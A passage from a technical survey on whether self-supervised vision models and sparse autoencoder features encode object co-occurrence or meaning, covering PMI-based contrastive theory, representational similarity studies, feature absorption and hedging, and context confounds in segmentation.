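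HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, reach a closely related result with a slightly different loss:

loss = −2 × mean over positive pairs of f(a)·f(b) + mean over negative pairs of (f(a)·f(b))²

f(a) is the vector the network produces for view a. If s stands for the dot product f(a)·f(b), one pair of views contributes −2 × p(a, b) × s + p(a) × p(b) × s² to the loss. This is lowest when s = p(a, b)/(p(a) × p(b)). The ideal dot product is therefore the ratio inside the PMI formula, without the logarithm.

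This version also applies to concept vectors. The average of the ideal vectors for all sky crops and the average for all sea crops have a dot product of 1.8. The dot product of each average with itself is 2 for sky, 5 for sea and 20 for boat, so the cosine between sky and sea is 1.8/√(2 × 5), or 0.57.

| Pair | PMI (bits) | Ideal dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky and sea | 0.85 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
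| Boat and sea | 2.17 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Boat and sky | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.25 |

The cosines for sky and sea and for boat and sea are the same ones that latent semantic analysis started from, using only lists of labels. An ideal network trained on pixels would therefore reproduce the label map without ever receiving a label. The theory doesn't settle which pair should look closest, because in the table the sea's nearest neighbour is the boat by dot product and the sky by cosine.

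### What the derivations assume

A real network can't store a separate ideal vector for every possible crop. HaoChen and colleagues show that if each vector has only k numbers, the best solution keeps the k strongest patterns in the table of links between views, which is the same kind of compression that latent semantic analysis uses. A network also tends to give similar vectors to crops that look alike, whichever photographs they came from, so appearance still affects the representation even if the loss depends only on co-occurrence.

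HaoChen and colleagues wanted to explain why a simple classifier can recognise categories from the learned vectors. Their proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The links between views form a limited number of clusters, each well connected inside.
- A single view is enough to recover the photograph's label, with an error of at most α.
- The network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss.

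They then prove that the classifier's error is at most about α/ρ², where ρ measures how hard it is to split a cluster. They expect α to be extremely small and say that crops of a cat and a dog are essentially never linked.

The 15% figure is hard to reconcile with a tiny α. Whenever a classifier gives two crops of one photograph different labels, at least one label is wrong. If this happens in 15% of pairs, at least 7.5% of the crop labels are wrong. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but it could not identify a photograph of a hedgehog from a crop of grass. Such links between categories are a source of error in the proof, but they could be what causes the relation between sky and sea.

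*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its proof assumes an idealised world of separate events, where each image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event and loses no information about it. Positive pairs are observations close together in time. Under these conditions, images and text have the same PMI, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities.

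Crops violate the last condition, because a patch of plain blue could come from thousands of photographs. The paper acknowledges that its proof does not cover observations that lose information, and presents PMI as one candidate for what networks converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what they converge on.

The proof also doesn't fully cover common practice. It uses dot products, while most contrastive methods use cosines. A view's cosine with itself is always 1, but its PMI with itself varies from view to view, so cosines can only approximate PMI. Several popular methods, including DINO, fall outside the proof because they use no negative pairs, though they still train the two crops to have similar representations.

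### Colours that appear side by side

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests the idea on colours. The researchers sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They grouped the colours into bins, calculated the PMI of every pair of bins, and mapped the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI lay close together. They also made maps from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three maps roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people.

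The image map was computed directly from co-occurrence counts, and no vision network was trained. The experiment therefore shows that the counts contain the layout of colours, but not that vision networks learn it from them.

It also complicates the contrast between appearance and co-occurrence. Neighbouring pixels usually lie on the same surface, where colour changes gradually, so similar colours appear side by side. At this scale, co-occurrence statistics reflect similarity in appearance. Whole objects that appear together are more likely than neighbouring pixels to look different, as a fork and a plate on the same table do.

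### Objects without backgrounds

Aubret and colleagues tested whether networks trained on ordinary photographs pick up such relations between objects. They took pictures of single objects from a dataset called THINGS, used a segmentation program to remove the backgrounds, and discarded poor cut-outs by hand. They also cut objects out of LVIS, a dataset of everyday scenes with a large vocabulary of labels. The co-occurrence counts came from scenes in COCO, ADE20K and LVIS, which gave three pairings of counts and cut-outs:

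- COCO-THINGS, with 736 cut-outs in 53 categories.
- ADE20K-THINGS, with 918 cut-outs in 77 categories.
- LVIS-LVIS, with 118,068 cut-outs in 1,002 categories.

They compared each layer with the counts through representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works as follows:

1. Average the layer's activations over all cut-outs of each category.
2. Compute the cosine between every two categories. For 53 categories, this gives 1,378 cosines.
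3. Make a matching table of how often the two categories appear together in the scene dataset.
4. Measure how well the two tables agree on the order of the pairs.

Last, they compared the two tables using Kendall's tau. For any two entries, such as fork–knife and fork–boat, the tables agree if both rank the same entry higher. Tau is the share of such comparisons on which the tables agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the invented collection, the counts are 180 for sky and sea, 45 for boat and sea, and 40 for boat and sky. If a layer gave these pairs cosines of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, the tables would agree on two of the three comparisons, and tau would be 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

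The next table gives tau times 100, first for the end of the backbone and then for the best layer of the projection head. All five networks learned from ImageNet without labels. ResNet50 and ViT are network designs.

| Network | COCO-THINGS | ADE20K-THINGS | LVIS-LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 (ResNet50) | 1.5 → 13.7 | 14.1 → 17.7 | 40.7 → 45.7 |
| BYOL (ResNet50) | 3.5 → 22.3 | 9.4 → 11.3 | 39.8 → 39.3 |
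| VICReg (ResNet50) | 2.6 → 16.8 | 11.2 → 17.2 | 37.1 → 49.0 |
| MoCoV3 (ViT) | 6.5 → 14.8 | 15.8 → 18.6 | 43.8 → 44.0 |
| DINO (ViT) | 9.0 → 33.4 | 19.3 → 22.4 | 39.8 → 43.3 |

If there are no ties, DINO's rise from 9.0 to 33.4 means the tables agree on about 67% of comparisons, up from about 55%. The average gain over the five networks is about 16 points on COCO-THINGS but only 3 or 4 on the other two pairings. The comparison also favors the projection head, because its score is the best of several layers while the backbone's comes from only one. That could explain some of the small gains, but hardly DINO's gain on COCO-THINGS.

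BYOL on LVIS is one exception to the pattern, and MoCoV3 with a ViT is another on a second measure. This measure is how often a category lies closer to one from its own setting, such as a kitchen, than to one from each of nine other settings, where chance is 10%. On COCO-THINGS, DINO rose from 43.5% in the backbone to 50.3% in the head, but MoCoV3 with a ViT fell from 39.9% to 38.9%. Aubret and colleagues have no explanation for either exception.

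### How firm the scores are

The RSA uses raw counts, although the theory predicts PMI. In the three-pair example, replacing the counts with PMI would raise tau from 0.33 to 1, because boat and sea would then come first in both tables.

Raw counts may also explain why every LVIS score is so high. LVIS has many rare categories, which have low counts and few cut-outs. With few cut-outs, their averages are noisier, which lowers their cosines with all other categories. The tables could therefore agree even if the layer held no information about context.

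Aubret and colleagues' results fit this explanation when they retrained several networks and compared single images instead of category averages. In a DINO network with a four-layer head, the backbone's LVIS score fell from 39.8 to 0.8, and the best score in the head fell from 42.2 to 15.0. They attribute the generally lower scores to features that vary between images of the same category. On COCO-THINGS, where the number of cut-outs per category probably varies less, the best score of a DINO network with a three-layer head rose from 21.4 to 23.4. These results support the head's advantage more than they support the high LVIS scores.

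The pattern across layers is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. Training applies the loss to the final layer's output, so similarity should be closest to PMI there, but the final layer often scores lowest. In BYOL, its COCO-THINGS score was −4.9, compared with 22.3 earlier in the head. Drawing crops together can explain why co-occurrence enters a network, but the PMI formula doesn't explain which layers it ends up in.

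Agreement with co-occurrence also appears outside the discarded projection head. CLIP's backbone, which learns from images with captions, scored 28.1 on COCO-THINGS, although captions that mention two things together could be a separate source of co-occurrence. The backbone of DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, scored 22.4. A ResNet50 trained with ImageNet labels scored 10.6 on COCO-THINGS, slightly more than DINO's backbone, and 23.5 on ADE20K-THINGS, more than the 22.4 of DINO's head. Agreement with co-occurrence therefore doesn't require training on paired crops. A supervised network could get it from resemblance, or from photographs whose single label also covers the surroundings.

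### Categories in the backbone, settings in the head

Aubret and colleagues tested whether a projection head scores higher simply because it represents objects better in general. They measured how often an image lay closer to another image of its own category than to images of other categories. On COCO-THINGS, DINO's success rate fell from 92.9% in the backbone to 86.0% in the last layer of the head. The head therefore loses some information about what an object is, while its middle layers gain information about where the object belongs.

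Networks trained with a non-linear head also scored higher than those trained without one on all datasets and measures, with one exception. On COCO-THINGS, SimCLR, a contrastive method, scored 14.2 with the non-linear head and 4.3 without it, while BYOL scored 22.5 with it and 2.3 without it. The exception was SimCLR's accuracy at matching settings on ADE20K-THINGS, which was slightly lower with the non-linear head.

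Researchers usually fit concept vectors in the backbone, because that is the part they keep. They may therefore see less co-occurrence structure than training created.

Aubret and colleagues also compared the layers with about 4 million human judgments from THINGS, in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. Pairs that people judged similar tended to appear together in scenes (tau = 0.266). In all five networks, some layer of the head matched the judgments better than the backbone did. VICReg had the largest gain, from 17.7 to 23.5.

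Across 101 layers from many networks, layers that agreed more with COCO co-occurrence also matched people better (r = 0.52). This correlation can't show that co-occurrence is the reason. In DINO, agreement with co-occurrence nearly quadrupled between the backbone and the head, but the match with people rose only from 30.5 to 31.1.

### Choosing what appears together

To find out what co-occurrence causes, researchers have to change it during training. Aubret and colleagues randomly assigned ImageNet's 1,000 classes to artificial contexts, so boats and elephants might share a context while forks and spoons did not. When forming positive pairs, they took the second view, with a chosen probability, from a different class in the same context rather than from the same photograph. They trained SimCLR and DINO on these pairs for 100 epochs.

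With 300 contexts, a probability of 0.3 worked best, improving ImageNet accuracy by up to 5.52% over ordinary training. Higher probabilities worked less well, and DINO's training collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9. Using more contexts, with fewer classes in each, also worked better.

This is a causal test of whether co-occurrence helps a network learn categories, but it measures accuracy, not the similarity between boats and elephants. The pairing also depends on labels. If every boat photograph can be paired with elephants, training pulls different boats towards the same elephants and so towards one another. With about three classes per context, this gives the network considerable information about which photographs belong to the same class. Co-occurrence in ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee such pairings, so the gain may overstate what it contributes.

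Other researchers regard pairs of different objects as a fault to correct. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) says that random crops harm performance by entangling objects with their backgrounds and with other objects that appear alongside them. It chooses better views using object locations inferred from the network itself. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that cropping around objects significantly improves classification, detection and segmentation over random scene crops. But *Revisiting Contrastive Methods* found only a small drop in performance on new tasks when it cropped more aggressively.

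These findings may be compatible. A moderate number of mixed pairs could help on ImageNet, where most pairs already show one object, while busy scenes produce too many. But the findings are all about performance, and a model can link boat and sea whether or not the link improves its performance.

### Random settings

*Learning Object Semantic Similarity with Self-Supervision* (Aubret, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested the effect on similarity more directly. The researchers simulated a person looking at one household object after another, using short videos of real objects in 80 categories. They assigned ten categories to each of eight settings, such as kitchen, bathroom and garage, and joined the videos into long sequences. After each clip, the sequence had a 10% chance of moving to another setting. Otherwise, the next clip showed an object from the same setting.

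The network learned similar representations for images that appeared close together in time. This follows the slowness principle, the hypothesis that the brain does the same for things seen in quick succession. The loss has the same form as the contrastive loss above, but the positive pair is two neighbouring images in a sequence instead of two crops of one photograph. A separate part of the network matched images with category labels, to imitate a child hearing names.

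The objects formed eight clusters, one for each setting, in the last hidden layer of the projection head trained on time. When every new clip came from a different setting, the clusters disappeared. Both cases used the same videos, so the objects looked the same, and the clusters must have come from the order in which the objects appeared.

The researchers also repeated the training and testing with categories assigned to settings at random. This was meant to rule out shared backgrounds, but it also controls for resemblance and shared kind, because objects in a random group have no particular reason to look alike or have similar uses. The head trained on time still grouped objects by setting almost as well as before, while the part trained on labels no longer could. The slight drop in the time-trained head's performance suggests that backgrounds, resemblance or kind had contributed a little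 to the original result.

This is the clearest evidence that co-occurrence during training can make a model represent unrelated concepts similarly, but it comes from an artificial sequence in which 90% of the transitions between clips stay within a setting and the settings never overlap. The backbone's output also contained a little information about setting, but the amount did not depend on how often the sequence changed setting, so that information probably did not come from temporal co-occurrence.

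The layers again specialised. The backbone was best for recognising an individual object, the first hidden layer of the head for its category, and the second for its setting. The same pattern appeared when the researchers left out the labels, so competition between the two training tasks did not cause it.

### Five months of looking

Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, replaced the artificial sequences with Ego4D, about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 931 people, or roughly five months of visual experience. For most of the video, a separate program predicted where the wearer was looking. The researchers cropped each frame around that point because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. They then trained MoCoV3 to produce similar representations for crops taken within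 a few seconds of each other.

They measured co-occurrence with GloVe, which learns a vector for each object so that the dot products between vectors reflect the logarithm of co-occurrence counts. They then compared these vectors with the networks' representations of THINGS pictures using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the results for COCO. The two figures for gaze crops across time are calculated from the reported gains.

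| Training views | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze crop, same frame | 0.320 | 0.406 |
| Gaze crop, frames close in time | 0.325 | 0.481 |
| Whole frame, same frame | 0.315 | 0.453 |
| Whole frame, frames close in time | 0.335 | 0.487 |

Pairing frames across time raised the match in all four comparisons, but only by 0.005 for the ResNet50 with gaze crops. Pairing whole frames across time gave the best match in both designs. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that objects that appear together are often spread across a scene, so a narrow crop misses some of them. Both results fit the idea that networks learn more about co-occurrence when positive pairs cover more objects.

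The researchers report very large effect sizes for the gaze-crop networks compared with networks trained on single whole frames. These effect sizes measure the difference in scores relative to the variation among 100 repeats of the GloVe fit. They don't show how much the scores would vary across retrained vision networks, which matters for differences as small as 0.005 or 0.010.

The networks also missed some obvious relations. Written descriptions of the Ego4D clips often mention cups and forks together, but a map of one network's similarities showed no links among cup, fork and banana, although it did link pizza with refrigerator and truck with motorcycle. Exposure to objects that appear together in everyday video was therefore not always enough to produce a visible link.

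### Could resemblance explain the agreement?

Objects from the same setting often look alike. Schaumlöffel and colleagues list settings that closely match the ten used for COCO-THINGS. The savanna objects are elephant, zebra and giraffe, the countryside objects are horse, sheep and cow, and the snowy mountain objects are skis and snowboard. A network could group many of these objects by shape or kind even if it had learned nothing about where they appear.

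Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested HMAX, an older model of vision whose features are not learned from images. Its match with the co-occurrence vectors was only 0.08 lower than that of their ResNet50 (roughly 0.245 against 0.325). Since HMAX can't have learned which objects appear together, its score must come from visual resemblance between objects, from the backgrounds that remain in the THINGS pictures, or from CKA itself, which can be well above zero by chance when there are many features and few categories. Shuffling the category names would show how much of each score is due to chance.

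Aubret and colleagues used cut-outs, which remove the background but keep the object's shape, colour and texture. Comparing the backbone with the head is a better control, because both receive the same pictures. But the two could represent resemblance differently. For example, training with altered colours might make the head less sensitive to colour and so more sensitive to shape. The head could then represent forks and knives as more similar even if co-occurrence had no effect.

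A statistical control would be to measure the agreement that remains after allowing for resemblance. For Kendall's tau, the formula is:

partial tau = (t₁ − t₂ × t₃) / √[ (1 − t₂²) × (1 − t₃²) ]

t₁ is the agreement between the layer and co-occurrence, t₂ between the layer and resemblance, and t₃ between co-occurrence and resemblance. If t₁ were 0.33 and the other two were 0.5 and 0.4, the partial tau would be about 0.16, half the original value. The values for t₂ and t₃ here are invented, because the projection-head study does not make this correction. The result would also depend on finding a good measure of resemblance, such as ratings of shape and colour by people who see the objects without their names.

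The random settings in the 2024 experiment rule out resemblance much more convincingly, but only for temporal sequences that the researchers designed. The missing experiment would change the pairing of ordinary photographs and then measure similarity. Using the same photographs, researchers could train one network on random crops and another on crops that always show the same object, then compare the cosine between boat and surfboard in each. If the cosine were lower in the second network, the pairing would have caused part of the similarity. If it were the same in both, shape would be a better explanation.

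Sky and sea would need a slightly different version, because neither has an outline that would make it recognisable as a cut-out. The second network could train on pairs in which both crops show sky or both show sea, but never on mixed pairs. Plain patches of sky and sea could then serve as test images. Some similarity between their representations would probably remain because sky and sea look alike, but the drop in similarity from the first network to the second would measure how much the mixed pairs had added.

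## Do features found without labels group by meaning or by joint activation?

The earlier sections used concept vectors built from images that people had labelled with a name, such as "sea". A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations, and it learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. People then name each feature by looking at the images that activate it. The choice of labelled examples therefore cannot make features similar, but the autoencoder still learns from photographs in which sky and sea appear together.

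### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard version:

f = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

Here x is the activation of one patch or image, f is the list of feature values, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The encoder, W_enc, sets the value of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. A feature fires when its value is above 0. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction per feature and sums these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The two b terms are constants. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values.

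In the four-number layer from the first section, sky was (2, 0, 1, 0) and sea was (2, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the dictionary contains both, plus a horizon feature with the direction (0, 1, 0, 0). The encoder can then read the value of horizon from the second number, sky from the third and sea from the fourth. A patch where sky meets sea might have the activation (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), which the decoder rebuilds exactly:

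0.5 × (2, 0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5)

If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.2. Without the horizon feature the penalty would be only 0.1, but the error would be 1, so the total loss would rise to 1.1. (Real autoencoders usually scale all directions to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

### Similar directions and joint activation

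Two features can be related because their directions are similar or because they fire together. Suppose each of the 180 invented photographs with both sky and sea is divided into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, with seven rows of sky, one row along the horizon and six rows of sea. All three features fire in the horizon row. The patch figures below cover these 180 photographs.

| Pair | Cosine of directions | Joint activation by patch | Joint activation by image |
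|---|---|---|---|
| Sky and sea | 0.8 | Sky fires on 14% of sea patches | Sky fires on 90% of sea images |
| Sea and horizon | 0 | Sea fires on all horizon patches | Sea fires on all horizon images |

The sky and sea features have similar directions but rarely activate on the same patch. The horizon feature always activates with the sea feature, even though their directions are unrelated. When joint activation is counted by image rather than by patch, sky and sea again look closely linked.

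*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where a high cosine shows that two features add similar directions, not that they are active on the same text. These two properties can differ because the decoder holds a feature's direction while the encoder determines when it fires. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an autoencoder can learn the correct direction for a feature that almost never fires because only a limited number of features can fire at once and others are usually selected.

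### 32,000 features in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, compared the directions of features in DINOv2 with how the features activate together. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and allowed about eight active features per patch. They required every feature's direction to be a blend of real activations because ordinary autoencoders often learn different features each time they are retrained.

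Fel and colleagues then made two tables with an entry for every pair of features. For joint activation, they multiplied the two features' values at each patch and added up the products. For geometry, they took the dot product of the two directions. The tables had a correlation of 0.28, so each accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The correlation was statistically significant, but with about 512 million pairs almost any correlation would be. On a map that placed features by direction, lines between the features that most often fired together ran across the whole map instead of staying within neighbourhoods. They conclude that joint activation has some influence on the geometry but is not its main organising principle.

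Features group partly by the task they are used for. Features that mattered for the same task, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, had more similar directions than randomly chosen features. Features that responded to outlines formed a tight cluster, even though they covered animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins, which are different kinds of things and not usually found together.

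The weak correlation is not good evidence that co-occurrence in photographs had little effect on DINOv2. The table counts features that fire on the same patch, and sky and sea can appear together in thousands of photographs while rarely sharing a patch. The limit of eight features also discourages similar directions from firing together, because one can represent most of what both would. The autoencoder may therefore show a weaker link than exists in the network. Counting joint activation over whole photographs would address the first problem but not the second.

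Another result from the same study shows how much it can matter whether joint activation is counted by patch or by image. For ImageNet classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fired all over the image except on the animal, and stopped firing when the researchers masked the animal. This "elsewhere" feature would regularly fire in the same image as a rabbit feature, but hardly ever on the same patch.

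Cosine can also understate how related two concepts are. Fel and colleagues found pairs of concepts with almost opposite directions, including white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. A white shirt and a black shirt differ only in colour, yet a cosine near −1 would normally suggest that they have little in common.

### Building a hierarchy from joint activation

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used joint activation to build a concept map instead of comparing it with one. They linked general "parent" features to more specific "child" features with a score from earlier work:

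C(parent, child) = (child's values, added up where both fire) / (child's values, added up wherever the child fires)

A score of 0.9 is the threshold for a link. If all the values are 1, the score is simply the share of the child's images in which the parent also fires. In the invented collection, it is 180/200 = 0.90 for sky as the parent of sea, 45/50 = 0.90 for sea as the parent of boat, and 40/50 = 0.80 for sky as the parent of boat. The hierarchy would therefore run from sky to sea to boat, although a sea isn't a kind of sky and a boat isn't a kind of sea. By patch, the score for sky and sea is only 0.14, and that link disappears. (Grandien and colleagues also remove groups whose top feature has fewer than five descendants, so this one would need a few more members to survive.)

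They evaluated the hierarchies with seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How alike the images that activate a feature are |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How alike the top images of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
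| Activation dominance | How often the parent's value is at least as high as the child's when both fire |
| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's value rises with its children's |

A hierarchy based on co-occurrence could do well on most of these metrics. Photographs with sky are probably more varied than photographs with sea, so sky would count as more abstract. Sibling similarity compares whole images in the CLIP and DINOv2 tests, so two children that share photographs would tend to look alike. Grandien and colleagues checked the structural metrics against ImageNet's own class hierarchy, where 94% of the links passed on abstractness and sibling similarity averaged 0.86. This shows that a real taxonomy scores well, but it doesn't establish that a hierarchy based on co-occurrence would score badly.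 Their definition also deliberately includes contextual links, such as treating a racket as a specific aspect of tennis.

The study trained six types of autoencoder, each with about 6,100 features, on images from a captioned web dataset. CLIP and DINOv2 supplied one activation per image, while Gemma-4, a vision-language model, supplied 280 patches. The table shows how many features ended up in a hierarchy, averaged over three training runs. It omits the sixth type, which has a fixed, built-in hierarchy.

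| Autoencoder | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 |
| Separate groups of features | 974 | 465 | 1,096 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 428 | 639 |
| Nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 |
| Step-by-step reconstruction | 0 | 0 | 245 |

The number of links depended more on the type of autoencoder than on the model, and for CLIP alone it ranged from 0 to 3,341. Grandien and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of learning good hierarchies mainly to how the autoencoders learn. They suggest that step-by-step reconstruction produces so few links because it reduces joint activation among features with similar directions. This is also the concern about the DINOv2 correlation above. The Gemma-4 column is harder to compare with the others because it counts patches.

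Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reason for such differences in *Projecting Assumptions*. Each type of autoencoder assumes a particular arrangement of concepts. The ReLU version assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, while TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. An autoencoder can miss concepts that don't fit its assumptions, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the vision model lacks the concept.

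Individual groups mix several kinds of relation. In one CLIP hierarchy, "birds" included chickens, which in turn included roosters, hens and eggs. Roosters and hens are kinds of chicken, but eggs only appear with them. The same group contained angels, probably because of their wings. Another group, which an automatic naming method labelled "asheville", centred on birds flying against open sky. Its children covered birds, images of the moon, and plants. Grandien and colleagues describe this as a grouping by spurious co-occurrence. The sky may connect the birds and the moon, but it is less clear why plants belong.

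### Pictures joined by words

One of the CLIP hierarchies had "pool" at the top, with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. Grandien and colleagues attribute the group to CLIP's training on images with captions, because a billiard table and a swimming pool look different but share a word. Appearance may still play a part, since AlexNet, which was trained without captions, also matched swimming pools and pool tables to the same early filter. A stronger test would be to train a CLIP-style model on German captions and see whether the group disappears, because German has unrelated words for the two.

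Stevens and colleagues found more useful groupings when they trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on CLIP and DINOv2 and looked at the image patches that activated each feature most. One CLIP feature fired on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature did not fire reliably on all of these, and its top ImageNet images had no clear connection to crashes. Another CLIP feature fired on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's paving pattern, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also fired on the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

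These examples are hand-picked, and the accident feature also responded to damaged metal in general, so appearance could explain some of its range. DINOv2 might also have a crash feature that this autoencoder didn't find. Stevens and colleagues suggest that captions made the difference, but CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images. Training the same network on the same images with and without captions would isolate the effect of the captions.

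Even if captions are the cause, the accident feature isn't clear evidence for meaning over co-occurrence. CLIP learns to match each image with its caption, and under the idealised theory in the previous section, the best score for an image-caption pair is its PMI. A cartoon of a crash and a news photograph of one can therefore become similar without ever appearing together, because both appear with words such as "crash". Sky and sea can become similar in the same way if both appear with boats.

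Co-occurrence with words, though, reflects meaning more than co-occurrence with objects does, because people choose words to say what a picture shows. A caption will often mention a crash and leave out the sky above it. Co-occurrence with words can still mislead when one word has two meanings, as with "pool". CLIP has not confused those two meanings completely, since it has separate features for swimming pools and billiards below the shared one. To measure how far the features follow meaning, researchers could compare pictures whose captions use different words for one thing, such as "crash" and "collision", with pictures whose captions use one word for different things, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine.

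### A feature can match a label without representing it

People name features from the images that activate them, and the name can be wrong even when the match is nearly perfect. In the invented collection, the horizon feature fires in 180 images, all of which contain sea, and misses only 20 sea images. Its F1 score for the label "sea", which combines precision (1.0) and recall (0.9), is 0.95. Editing a photograph to hide the horizon behind a cliff, while leaving the sea in view, would expose the mistake.

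Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to human labels. To test them, they used an image generator to make 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes that differed by one removed object and 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute. If a feature represents umbrellas, removing the umbrella should turn the feature off.

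Features that matched labels better did not always respond better to edits. In TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with labels improved until the dictionary reached 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types of autoencoder responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. The dictionaries had at most 4,096 features and were trained on fairly small datasets, so the result may not hold for the much larger dictionaries of Fel and colleagues or Stevens and colleagues. But it does mean that a convincing set of top images is not enough to name a feature.

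### How an autoencoder can merge features

The sparsity penalty can produce a relation between features that isn't in the network. Suppose the network represents sea and horizon with directions at right angles, both of length 1, and the horizon appears only where there is sea. On a horizon patch, an accurate dictionary gives both features a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can lower this penalty by turning the horizon feature's direction halfway towards sea and keeping the sea feature at zero on those patches. The horizon feature alone, with a value of √2, then reconstructs the patch exactly, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

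The two features now have a cosine of 0.71 instead of 0, and they never fire together, although the network always activates both on these patches. The autoencoder makes the features more similar in direction, and less often active together, than they are in the network. Researchers call this absorption. Grandien and colleagues found signs of a milder form in every type of autoencoder that produced a hierarchy. In many groups, the parent fired more weakly when the child fired more strongly, though both still fired.

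Absorption requires one feature that never appears without the other. Sky and sea don't meet this condition, but they can still merge through what *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. This happens when the dictionary is too small to hold both features, and the reconstruction error causes it, not the penalty. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for sea but none for sky, and the sea feature fires with a value of 1 on every sea image. Sky is in 40% of the other images, so the constant b_dec settles at 0.4 sky. The error is then lowest when the sea feature has the direction sea + 0.5 sky, the same vector that subtracting the averages of labelled images gave.

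Chanin and colleagues demonstrated hedging by training an autoencoder with room for only one feature on artificial data that contained two. The second feature appeared in 20% of the cases with the first and 10% of those without it. With a weak sparsity penalty, the autoencoder mixed the two. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it learned the first feature correctly, so a strong penalty can also prevent merging. When the autoencoder had room for both features, it learned both correctly despite their correlation.

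Real dictionaries may never be large enough. Chanin and colleagues took autoencoders trained on a language model's activations, added 64 features to each, continued the training, and measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. The shift was smaller in larger dictionaries, which ranged from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never fell to the level expected from chance.

Allowing too few active features has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder trained on artificial data learned every feature correctly when it averaged 11 active features, the true number. With only 5, it mixed features that tended to appear together. Nobody knows the right number for a DINOv2 patch, so the limit of eight could be too low for some patches.

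An autoencoder's training photographs can therefore affect the results much as probing images do, because concepts that often appear together in them can be mixed in the features even if the network keeps them apart. To measure this, researchers could train several autoencoders on one unchanged network, some on ordinary photographs and others on photographs in which sky is equally common with and without sea. If every autoencoder had a recognisable feature for sky and another for sea, researchers could compare the cosine between those features across the two groups. If the cosines differed more between the groups than within them, the difference would have to come from the autoencoders' photographs, since the network was the same.

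## What happens when objects are taken out of their usual surroundings?

If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, changing the water should change the network's output. Researchers test this by editing photographs to remove an object's surroundings, replace them, or put the object where it doesn't belong. They then run the same network on the original and edited versions, so any difference in output must come from the edit. However, it is hard to make an edit that changes only one thing.

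### When the sea counts as part of the boat

Some early evidence that networks confuse objects with their surroundings came from weakly supervised segmentation, in which a network learns to outline objects from labels for whole images. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, pointed out that a network can't learn from such labels alone to distinguish a train from its tracks, or a snowmobile from snow, if the two consistently appear together.

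Kamalzare, Kahani and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation*, measured the problem on Pascal VOC. One widely used method labelled almost 70% of background pixels as boat, presumably counting only photographs that contain boats. The figure for trains was more than 45%. Another group had already added training images for every class, but this barely helped with boats and trains, because most of the new boats were also on water.

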